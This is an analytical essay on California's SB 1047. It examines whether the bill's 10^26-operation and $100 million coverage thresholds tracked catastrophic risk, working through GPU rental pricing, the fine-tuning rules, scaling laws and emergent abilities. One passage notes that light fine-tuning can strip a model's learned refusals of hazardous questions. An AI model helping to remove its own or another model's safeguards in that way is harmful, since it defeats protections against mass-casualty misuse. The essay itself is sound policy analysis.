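# Did SB 1047's Compute and Cost Thresholds Track Actual Risk?

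## SB 1047, its thresholds and the harms they were meant to catch

California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models of the day. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, supported it, while the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations opposed it. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, and the Senate gave final approval the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

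The bill applied to "covered models", whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing at average cloud market prices. Lower compute and cost thresholds applied to new models that a developer made by giving a covered model a large amount of further training. Wiener and his allies treated these thresholds as proxies for danger, and much of the fight over the bill was about whether they were good proxies.

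### What a developer would have had to do

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required a developer to do several things before training began. The developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol that explained how it would test the model and when it would order a shutdown. The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, so a company that published a model for anyone to download did not need a way to shut down other people's copies.

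The bill required developers, before releasing a model, to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model, or use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. From 1 January 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general, who could sue. For violations that caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could reach 10 percent of the market price of the model's training compute, and 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the cost threshold, those maximums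 come to $10 million and $30 million.

The thresholds decided which developers had to test their models, and the test results affected what they could release. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), in its June analysis of an earlier version, stressed that the bill created no licensing regime and did not ban models above a certain size. Covering a harmless model would therefore have had very different consequences from missing a dangerous one. The developer of the harmless model would pay for a protocol, tests and audits, and could then release it. Nothing in the bill required the developer of the missed model to look for the danger.

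One provision also applied to models below the thresholds. A developer of a covered model could not silence or punish an employee who had reasonable cause to warn the attorney general about an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the warning concerned a model that was not covered. The provision did not apply to companies with no covered model.

### What counted as a critical harm

The legislature listed four kinds of critical harm:

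- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power plants, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it (one requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence);
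- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill gave no number for "mass casualties", but its definition of harm set a high bar overall. An AI system that discriminates against job applicants, leaks medical records or produces deepfakes can do real damage without coming close to meeting that definition. The "actual risk" that the thresholds had to track was the risk of catastrophe, so faulting them for missing such systems is an objection to the bill's scope.

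SB 1047 also covered only the risk that the model itself added. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Repeating a page of a published chemistry textbook adds no risk in this sense, but explaining to a novice the steps the textbook leaves out might add a great deal. Harm also did not count if someone combined the model with other software and the model did not materially contribute to what the combination could do.

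SB 1047 defined critical harm as harm from a covered model or a "covered model derivative", meaning a copy or modified version of one. Under a literal reading of that definition, a model below the thresholds could not cause a critical harm, so the thresholds could never miss one. Judging them therefore requires setting aside the covered-model requirement and asking which models, above or below the thresholds, could cause harms of the listed kinds and severity.

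The exclusion for public information raises a similar difficulty. It applied to information available from sources other than a covered model, which seems to include a freely downloadable model below the thresholds. On that reading, a dangerous small model would escape the bill and would also exempt a covered model that gave out the same information. A court might have read the clause more sensibly, but none ever had to interpret it.

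### What 10^26 operations means

Training a model consists mostly of multiplying and adding numbers, over and over, while adjusting the numerical parameters inside the model that determine its output. Each multiplication or addition is one operation. Engineers usually write FLOP, for floating-point operation, when the numbers may have fractional parts, and speak of integer operations when they are whole numbers; the bill counted both alike. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train the model, and a rough figure for it comes from three quantities:

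training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of training

Suppose a developer runs 30,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip sustains 400 trillion (4 × 10^14) operations per second. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, which gives

30,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 1.04 × 10^26

and the run just crosses the compute threshold. Half as many chips running for twice as long would produce the same total.

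This total measures how many operations are performed, not how fast. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has traveled; the speed of the chips would then be the speedometer reading. Journalists covering the bill sometimes confused the two. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, published while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, described the threshold as 10^26 calculations each second. No computer at the time was remotely that fast. The bill separately regulated operators of large computing clusters, and it set the bar for a cluster at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, a millionth of the speed ABC News described. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its maximum speed, would need a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations.

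### Where the number came from

The figure came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023), which required companies to report to the government on models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. This threshold was to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined a set of technical conditions, which the Secretary would then keep up to date. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025).

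Biden's order mainly required companies to report what they were training, how they protected the finished model from theft, and how it performed in red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to get harmful behavior out of it. Wiener's bill used the same threshold to trigger heavier consequences, including audits, penalties and a possible bar on release. A threshold that works well enough for deciding who must file a report may or may not be suitable for deciding who faces those consequences.

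In 2024 the threshold of 10^26 operations was above the training compute of every known model. Wiener's office said in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* that models at that level would be "substantially more powerful than any system that exists today". By June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was telling legislators that the threshold was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any existing model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* puts it at about five times the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. These comparisons rest on outside estimates because developers kept many of their training figures private.

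Wiener defended the threshold in a letter that summer to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that opposed the bill. According to ABC News, he called it a clear way to exclude many models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm, and added that existing public models had already been tested for highly hazardous capabilities. The threshold separated models that people had already examined from those nobody had yet built. Wiener's reasoning is a decent argument for placing it above the models of 2024, but it gives no reason to think that danger begins at or near 10^26 operations.

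The committee acknowledged the uncertainty, calling it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. It thought that better data and designs might one day make a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous, in which case the threshold would be too high. It also thought that models trained with 10^26 operations might prove completely harmless, and that testing them rigorously might make little sense in five years if models a thousand times larger existed. Its remedy was to let a state agency revise the threshold from 2027.

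### How a proxy goes wrong

A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure. Suppose a city wants sprinklers in every building where a fire could trap a crowd. Judging each building properly would require an expert inspection, so the city instead requires sprinklers in all buildings taller than 20 meters. Anyone can read the height off the plans before construction starts, and height is related to the danger because people on upper floors take longer to get out. But the rule also covers a tall grain silo that hardly anyone enters (over-inclusion) and misses a one-story nightclub with a single exit (under-inclusion).

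If the city lowers the limit to 10 meters, the rule will cover more dangerous buildings and more harmless ones, but it will still miss the nightclub. The nightclub is dangerous because of its crowd and single exit, so any height limit low enough to cover it would also cover the bungalow next door. Changing the limit helps when it is set at the wrong height, but the city needs another rule for dangers that height does not measure.

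For SB 1047, over-inclusion means covering a model that is above both thresholds but has no realistic ability to cause a critical harm. Ben Horowitz, a founder of Andreessen Horowitz, raised a possible example on a podcast when he asked what would happen if curing cancer required a model trained with 10^26 operations. The example is imperfect, because a regulator worried about biological weapons might well want a model that good at biology tested. Under-inclusion means missing a model that falls short of either threshold but could still cause a critical harm.

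ABC News reported that when the bill reached Newsom, no publicly available model met its thresholds, so it did not wrongly cover any public model. The immediate argument was over the models it left out. GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B all fell below 10^26 operations, although estimates put each of them above 10^25, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. If any of the three could have materially enabled a critical harm, the bill's thresholds missed a dangerous model, but Wiener said testing had shown that none of them could.

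Training compute is only indirectly linked to harm. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, but how dangerous that model is depends on what it can do, who uses it and what safeguards are in place. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) rates even a model's capabilities as an imperfect proxy for risk, and training compute as "only a very imperfect proxy". It concludes that a compute threshold should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) instead treats compute as an initial filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny. SB 1047 mostly used compute this way, since its ban on release depended on unreasonable risk and was never triggered by size alone. However, such a filter is useful only if it picks out the dangerous models.

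Newsom (2024) doubted that the thresholds would catch these harms. His veto message said a key issue was whether to base the threshold for regulation on "the cost and number of computations needed to develop an AI model", or to evaluate "the system's actual risks" regardless of those factors. He objected that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill did not account for where a system was deployed. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked a basis in empirical evidence "patently absurd".

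Newsom's alternatives are less opposed than he suggested, because SB 1047 required developers to evaluate the actual risks of models that met its cost and computation thresholds. A model below either threshold needed no evaluation. His question is therefore whether the models that most needed testing would have met both thresholds.

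## How the compute and cost tests worked together

The final text of SB 1047 would have covered a newly trained model only if it exceeded both the compute and cost thresholds. It would not have covered a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations for $90 million, or one trained with 9 × 10^25 operations for $150 million.

Only computing counted toward the $100 million. A developer could spend another $100 million on salaries without moving any closer to the cost threshold. Both thresholds therefore depended on the number of operations, and the price of an operation determined which of them was harder to cross:

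compute needed for coverage = the larger of 10^26 and ($100 million ÷ price per operation)

When computing is expensive, a training run costs $100 million before it reaches 10^26 operations, so whether the model is covered depends on the compute threshold. When computing is cheap, the run reaches 10^26 operations first, and coverage depends on the cost threshold.

### The price of 10^26 operations

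Suppose a chip can perform at most 10^15 operations per second. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose also that this one averages 40 percent of its maximum. That leaves 4 × 10^14 operations per second, or 1.44 × 10^18 in an hour. The number of chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) needed to reach the compute threshold is

10^26 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 69 million

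At a rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $174 million, so the compute threshold determines whether the model is covered. At $1.25, the same run costs only $87 million, and the developer doesn't reach the $100 million threshold until it has used 80 million chip-hours, or about 1.15 × 10^26 operations. The two thresholds coincide at a rent of $1.44.

A model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations would therefore be covered at $2.50 but not at $1.25, even though it would be equally able to help someone make a weapon in both cases.

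When SB 1047 was in the legislature, the compute and cost thresholds nearly coincided, because estimates put the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations at around $100 million. In March 2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated the cost on two types of Nvidia AI chip in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* For the H100, then Nvidia's latest, he assumed 2 × 10^15 operations per second, 40 percent utilization and $2 an hour per chip, and got $69 million. Multiplying this by 1.5 to allow for bugs and cluster failures gave $104 million. For the older A100, at 60 percent utilization and $0.80 an hour, he got $119 million. That summer the law firm Foley also put the cost of 10^26 operations at approximately $100 million.

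Clark's allowance for failures might not have counted toward the $100 million. The cost test was based on the computing power used to train the model, and a developer could argue that operations lost in a crashed run were not used to train it. If a court disagreed, those operations would have counted toward both the $100 million and the 10^26-operation thresholds.

Clark's H100 figure also assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which stores each number in 8 binary digits. It is less precise than 16-bit arithmetic, but the H100 performs about twice as many operations per second. (Its 16-bit maximum is close to the 10^15 in the example above.) SB 1047 counted 8-bit and 16-bit operations the same way. A developer who switched from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would perform about the same number of operations and pay roughly half as much for them.

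### Which market price?

A group of the bill's opponents argued in R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* that the cost of a training run is often hard to state. They also expected the new state regulator to search companies' finances for models that should have been covered.

The cost threshold used cloud prices rather than the developer's actual spending, which removed part of the difficulty of applying it. Google trains models on its own chips in its own data centers, but it would still have had to price its runs at cloud rates. A company with a large discount could not have used it to get under $100 million. The legislature also clarified when to assess the price. The June text said "at the time of training", which is vague for a run that lasts months, and the final text changed this to the start of training.

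The average market price itself was much less certain. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared two measures of H100 rents in mid-October 2026. An index of actual transactions at specialized AI cloud companies stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate, from 36 listings, was $3.53. The spread between individual sellers is far wider. According to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026), an H100 rented for as little as $1.38 an hour on small clouds and marketplaces and as much as $12.29 from the largest cloud companies. Putting these rents into the formula, at 40 percent utilization, gives the following:

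| H100 rent per hour | Cost of 10^26 operations, 16-bit | Cost of 10^26 operations, 8-bit | Coverage begins, 16-bit | Coverage begins, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.38 (lowest, IntuitionLabs) | $96 million | $48 million | 1.04 × 10^26 | 2.09 × 10^26 |
| $2.74 (transactions, EconoTimes) | $190 million | $95 million | 10^26 | 1.05 × 10^26 |
| $3.53 (advertised, EconoTimes) | $245 million | $123 million | 10^26 | 10^26 |
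| $12.29 (highest, IntuitionLabs) | $853 million | $427 million | 10^26 | 10^26 |

At $2.74 an hour, a training run of 1.02 × 10^26 operations costs $194 million in 16-bit arithmetic, and the model is covered. In 8-bit arithmetic the same run costs $97 million, and the model is not covered. If the developer instead uses the advertised rate of $3.53, the 8-bit run costs $125 million and the model is covered again. The choice of arithmetic and price index has little to do with whether the model could cause a critical harm.

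The bill did not name an index, a type of chip or a length of contract, and left the matter to the developer's reasonable assessment. Suitable indexes exist. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a weighted average of rents from large clouds, smaller specialists and marketplaces, combined with surveys of contract prices. But *The Great GPU Shortage*, from the same research firm, reports separate prices for rentals ranging from on-demand use to five-year contracts. A developer who needed tens of thousands of chips for several months could reasonably have picked a cheaper series than the hourly price of a single chip.

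A training run's total also depends on which operations are counted. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose outputs helped to train V3. The paper proposes letting developers use reasonable estimates, much as accountants estimate the fair value of an asset, but requiring them to file an itemized report that an auditor could check. SB 1047 did not require such a report from developers who concluded that a model fell just short of the thresholds.

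That omission partly supports the coalition's worry about investigations. Anyone who suspected a developer of understating its estimate would have had to investigate. The Frontier Model Division, the regulator the coalition feared, was removed from the bill in August, which left that job to the attorney general. The relevant records would have been logs of chip-hours and a price calculation, much less than a company's finances.

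This uncertainty matters only near the thresholds. A run of 10^27 operations costs about $480 million even in 8-bit arithmetic at the lowest rent in the table. On H100s, the cost threshold could exempt only models trained with between 10^26 and about 2.1 × 10^26 operations, and at average rents the range is much narrower. Newer chips widen the range, and a chip that performed twice as many operations per dollar would double its upper end.

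Inflation indexing would also have widened the range a little. From 1 January 2026, the $100 million threshold would have risen each year with California's consumer price index. If consumer prices rose 3 percent a year, five adjustments would take it to about $116 million. In the earlier example with chips at $1.25 an hour, coverage would then begin at 1.34 × 10^26 operations instead of 1.15 × 10^26. Indexing would have kept the threshold's general purchasing power steady, but chip rental prices do not follow consumer prices.

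### The June amendment

The bill had no cost threshold in the spring of 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, described two ways for a model to be covered. It could exceed 10^26 operations, or developers could reasonably expect it to perform about as well as such a model on common benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. The performance clause in the California Legislature's text of 16 April covered any model likely to match what more than 10^26 operations would achieve "in 2024", which gave the clause a fixed reference point.

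Because the clause fixed the year, it would have covered smaller and smaller models over time, as improved methods let developers reach the same performance with less compute. It was the only part of the definition that could cover a newly trained model below 10^26 operations.

The clause would also have been awkward to apply. No model was known to have been trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, so developers would have had to guess how well such a model would have performed. They would have had to predict their own model's scores as well, because the bill's duties began before training. The clause's benchmarks also measured general performance rather than the ability to cause a critical harm.

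On 5 June the California Legislature removed the performance clause and added the cost threshold. Wiener had announced the $100 million figure at a town hall, where he said, "We're not looking to cover startups," according to Transformer's *Wiener*. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that critics feared many models would soon pass 10^26 operations and that the performance clause would catch small ones. The first fear was reasonable. As *Training Compute Thresholds* points out, smaller developers can afford to cross any threshold that counts only operations once computing gets cheap enough.

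The cost threshold was meant to identify developers who could bear the burden of compliance, and it was a weak proxy for danger. Any information about danger in the definition came from the compute threshold, and the cost threshold could only exclude models that had met it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who wanted a stronger bill, objected strongly in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. He wrote that "the 10^26 requirement is dead" and that only the $100 million threshold now mattered. The bill would have grown stricter over time under the spring text, but would grow weaker under the June text because developers could perform more operations for $100 million as computing got cheaper. He thought the price of 10^26 operations would probably fall below $100 million before the end of 2024.

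The formula supports Clark's view of the direction, but the pace has been less dramatic, at least for the H100. AI CERTs reports that one index of H100 rents fell from $3.06 to $2.36 an hour in the months up to June 2025, but the transaction index in October 2026 was $2.74, well above the $2 that Clark assumed. (The two indexes may not be strictly comparable.) In late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus and falling rents. Because rents for a given chip go up as well as down, faster chips and lower-precision arithmetic are more dependable reasons to expect cheaper operations.

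Removing the performance clause was probably more serious than adding the cost threshold. The cost threshold exempted models trained with slightly more than 10^26 operations, while removing the performance clause exempted every newly trained model below that number, however capable.

Mowshowitz himself thought the practical damage might be small, because the largest developers would soon spend far more than $100 million on a run. By the time a given model could be trained for $100 million, someone else would already have trained a bigger one. The spring bill dealt with over-inclusion through a "limited duty exemption", which a developer in that position could have claimed by certifying that its model was no more capable than another that was exempt or plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had the exemption removed later in June, partly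 because developers had to claim it before the model existed. If the performance clause had survived without the exemption, the full set of duties would have applied to every model that reached the 2024 level, including harmless ones from small companies.

### The cheaper rival

The coalition letter's signatories called it nonsensical that a company training a model above the threshold would be regulated "in perpetuity", while a competitor that trained a similar model six months later and paid less for computing would not be.

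A fall in chip rents could leave one of two identical models covered and the other not. On the chip from the worked example, a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations costs $191 million at $2.50 an hour and $95 million at $1.25. Only the model trained at the higher price is covered. Rents would probably take more than six months to fall that far, though. H100 rents fell 23 percent, from $3.06 to $2.36 an hour, and a drop of that size takes a run below $100 million only if it previously cost less than about $130 million.

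Whether the rival's exemption under the cost threshold matters for safety depends on what the first company's tests find. If they show that the first model cannot cause a critical harm, a rival model with the same abilities is probably harmless too, and exempting it adds little risk. If they show that the first model could help someone build a biological weapon, the first company has to add safeguards or keep the model off the market. But the bill doesn't require the rival to test its model, even though there is now good reason to think it is dangerous too.

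The committee said the legislature might have to change the cost threshold if 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and models of that size proved broadly capable of causing critical harms, because the state agency could adjust only the number of operations.

Casper and colleagues recommend covering a model that exceeds either a cost threshold or a compute threshold, rather than requiring both as SB 1047 did, because developers can substitute spending for computing. Data written by people is expensive but uses almost no computing, while machine-generated data is cheap but uses a lot. Under SB 1047, this change would have helped less than they hope, because the bill counted only the cost of computing and not what a developer paid people to write. It would still have kept coverage from weakening over time, since coverage would have begun at whichever threshold a model reached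 first, and so never above 10^26 operations. At the worked example's price of $2.50 an hour, coverage would have begun at 5.8 × 10^25 operations, bringing in more models, including more harmless ones.

### The fine-tuning thresholds

Developers often fine-tune a trained model, which means training it further on new data. SB 1047 used compute and cost to decide when the result was a new model and who was responsible for it. In the final text, fine-tuning a covered model created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did the fine-tuning then took on the duties of a developer. Otherwise, the original developer remained responsible for guarding against dangerous modifications.

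The 5 June text set the fine-tuning threshold at 25 percent of the compute used to train the original model. The Assembly committee replaced the percentage with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations, which is 30 percent of the original compute for a model at the 10^26 threshold but only 3 percent for a model ten times larger. In August Wiener added a $10 million minimum cost. At $2.74 an hour on H100s, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $57 million in 16-bit arithmetic and $29 million in 8-bit, so the minimum made no difference at those prices. It was meant to protect small developers from future regulations. Nathan Calvin, who was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that no agency could lower the minimum, so people who spent less than that on fine-tuning would never have obligations under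 the bill.

The Assembly committee doubted the number even as it proposed it. Fine-tuning takes far less compute than initial training, and the committee was not sure that an original developer could guarantee a model would stay safe after modifications using up to nearly a third of the original compute. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), according to leaked specifications that the committee cited and thought roughly right. By contrast, OpenAI told its customers that a model's behavior starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at about 200,000 tokens.

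If a model took 10^26 operations to train on 13 trillion tokens, a single pass over 200,000 tokens, one 65-millionth as many, would need about 1.5 × 10^18 operations, or roughly an hour on one chip from the worked example. The fine-tuning threshold was about 20 million times higher.

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior without giving it a new dangerous capability. A hundred examples might teach a model to answer in rhyme, but they are unlikely to teach it virology it has never seen. If a model already knows the virology and has learned to refuse such questions, however, a little fine-tuning may be enough to make it stop refusing. The fine-tuning threshold made some sense as a way to divide responsibility between two companies. It could not work as a proxy for danger, because any threshold low enough to cover the removal of safeguards would also cover a hobbyist teaching a model to rhyme.

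The August change also seems to have left a gap in the definition of "covered model derivative". The June version included every copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. The final version included such a copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy that someone fine-tuned for $5,000 was neither a covered model nor a derivative of one. This was probably a mistake, because *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model. Calvin's account also suggests that the $10 million threshold was meant to spare small fine-tuners from duties, and nothing in it suggests that their models should fall outside the bill.

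The loophole might have mattered most for large developers. A company could have trained a covered model, fine-tuned it for $1 million and argued that the ban on releasing dangerous models didn't apply to the version it released. But a court could have treated the company's own fine-tuning as part of the original training. The bill also required the company to test for the risks of later modifications, whatever they cost, and harm done with the fine-tuned version could still have counted as "materially enabled" by the original covered model. The loophole would most likely have led only to litigation.

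Another gap looks more deliberate, because the fine-tuning rule applied only to models that were already covered. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes it, and an unrelated company trains it further with 3 × 10^25. The finished model has used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but neither company has performed 10^26 and the starting model was never covered. Calvin says that a fine-tuner had duties only if it performed the whole fine-tuning amount itself, and that ordinary legal principles would stop people from deliberately splitting up a run. Casper and colleagues would go further and consider counting a model that the same developer had published within, say, the previous six months. That would still miss two companies acting independently, whose model could be as dangerous as one trained by a single company.

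## Why training compute was expected to signal dangerous capability

SB 1047 counted operations because its supporters expected larger training runs to produce more dangerous models. That expectation depends on four claims:

- training with more compute lowers a model's prediction error;
- a model with lower prediction error can do more things;
- some of those things are dangerous;
- dangerous capabilities raise the chance of a critical harm.

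In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler describe much the same chain of correlations. They conclude that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk because none of those correlations is perfect.

Compute may correlate with risk more weakly than with capability, because capability is itself an imperfect predictor of risk. Suppose compute correlated with capability at 0.7 and capability with risk at 0.5, where 1 is a perfect correlation. In the simplest case, where compute is connected to risk only through capability, compute and risk would correlate at only 0.35. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for critical harms.

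### More compute lowers prediction error

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time. Researchers score each prediction by its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and average the losses over a large body of text. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 50 percent, and falls to 0.11 if the probability was 90 percent.

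Loss falls along a regular curve as models grow, and researchers call this curve a scaling law. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, use a simple version:

loss = (N ÷ c)^α

Here N is the number of parameters in the model, c is a positive constant that fits the curve to a particular family of models, and α is a negative number that sets how steeply loss falls. A curve of the same form fits when training compute takes the place of N. If α were −0.05, ten times as much compute would multiply the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 operations would then cut the loss by 11 percent, and going on to 10^27 would cut what remained by another 11 percent. (Real text is never fully predictable, so loss cannot fall all the way to zero as this version implies.)

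This claim has the best support of the four. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) cites loss curves that hold over more than seven orders of magnitude, so a step from 10^25 to 10^26 extends them only slightly.

But each curve describes one training method. OpenAI recently published the losses of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. With a fixed method, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, so better methods probably explain much of the faster decline.

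Loss also falls as steadily between 10^24 and 10^25 operations as between 10^25 and 10^26, so a legislature that wants to set a compute threshold has to base it on something other than the curve.

### Lower error usually means broader capability

Loss is an average over all the text in the sample, including recipes, sports reports and computer code. A model can lower it by getting better at common phrases, without learning any virology. A virology exam depends on a tiny part of what the model has read. This is why the score on a particular test can change erratically while the loss falls smoothly.

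*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved predictably with loss on only 18 (39 percent). On the rest, it jumped, fluctuated, got worse or showed no trend. The results also depended on the text used to measure loss. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve faster than models trained on another, but the order reversed when the researchers measured loss on computer code instead.

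Some of these models had no more than a billion parameters, so the 39 percent may not carry over to frontier models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also cites a study with more regular results than that figure suggests. In that study, loss corresponded closely to capability, even across model designs, as long as the training data stayed the same. A company scaling up its own recipe can therefore forecast capability fairly well, but a regulator has a harder job because it must compare companies that train on different data.

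Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the long initial run on a large body of text, but does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of Kaplan's post, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss (0.904 and 0.902) but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss (0.876) but scored 137, below o3. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among downloadable reasoning models, capability at a fixed loss has risen about half as fast as the capability of the best such models.

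Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress in prediction is the key to understanding advances in AI. The company's record supports this to some extent. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A developer could know the next model's loss in advance and still not know whether the model could help someone design a pathogen.

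### Do capabilities appear suddenly?

If dangerous abilities appear without warning, tests on smaller models will not reveal them in time. In the standard version of this worry, Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" gives arithmetic as one example, mainly adding and subtracting three-digit numbers. Scores for versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Scores for Google's LaMDA models jumped at about 10^23. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and another large model did no better than guessing, even at about 5 × 10^23 operations. Google's PaLM did better than guessing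 at 2.5 × 10^24, a fortieth of SB 1047's compute threshold.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and the model gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others. The usual score counts the answer only if all five digits are right, which happens with that probability raised to the fifth power. Another way to score the answer is to count the wrong digits:

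| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The model gets one fewer digit wrong at each step, but its all-or-nothing score barely moves at first and then rises sharply.

When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's actual answers in roughly this way, the jump in arithmetic disappeared. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, depended on two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

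This explains many of the jumps, but probably not all. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that loss on six of their tasks improved while the scores stayed near chance, and noted that this did not let anyone predict when the scores would rise. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model needs a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty, and changing the scoring would not change that requirement. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that smoother scores remove some jumps but not others.

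For critical harms, the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. Suppose making a weapon takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins the result. An attacker whose adviser is right 95 percent of the time at each step would succeed about 8 percent of the time. If the adviser were right 99 percent of the time, the attacker would succeed about 61 percent of the time. Real attackers can check their work and try again, so the change would be less abrupt, but a smooth improvement in the model could still produce a rapid increase in danger. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument suggests that a developer who measured reliability at each step might see the increase coming. Heim and Koessler agree that such measures could help with forecasting, but warn that finding the right one is hard.

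Emergence is therefore a reason to test any model much larger than those already examined, which is close to Wiener's argument for setting the threshold above the models of 2024. But it doesn't establish a specific compute threshold. In the arithmetic example, one model family needed five times as much compute as the other, and Wei and colleagues expected abilities to emerge at smaller scales with better data.

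### From dangerous capability to harm

The claim that some capabilities are dangerous is the easiest of the four to accept. Many skills can be used for good or bad purposes. For example, a model that can find flaws in software can find them for a criminal. As models become broadly more capable, they will probably also improve at the skills on the legislature's list.

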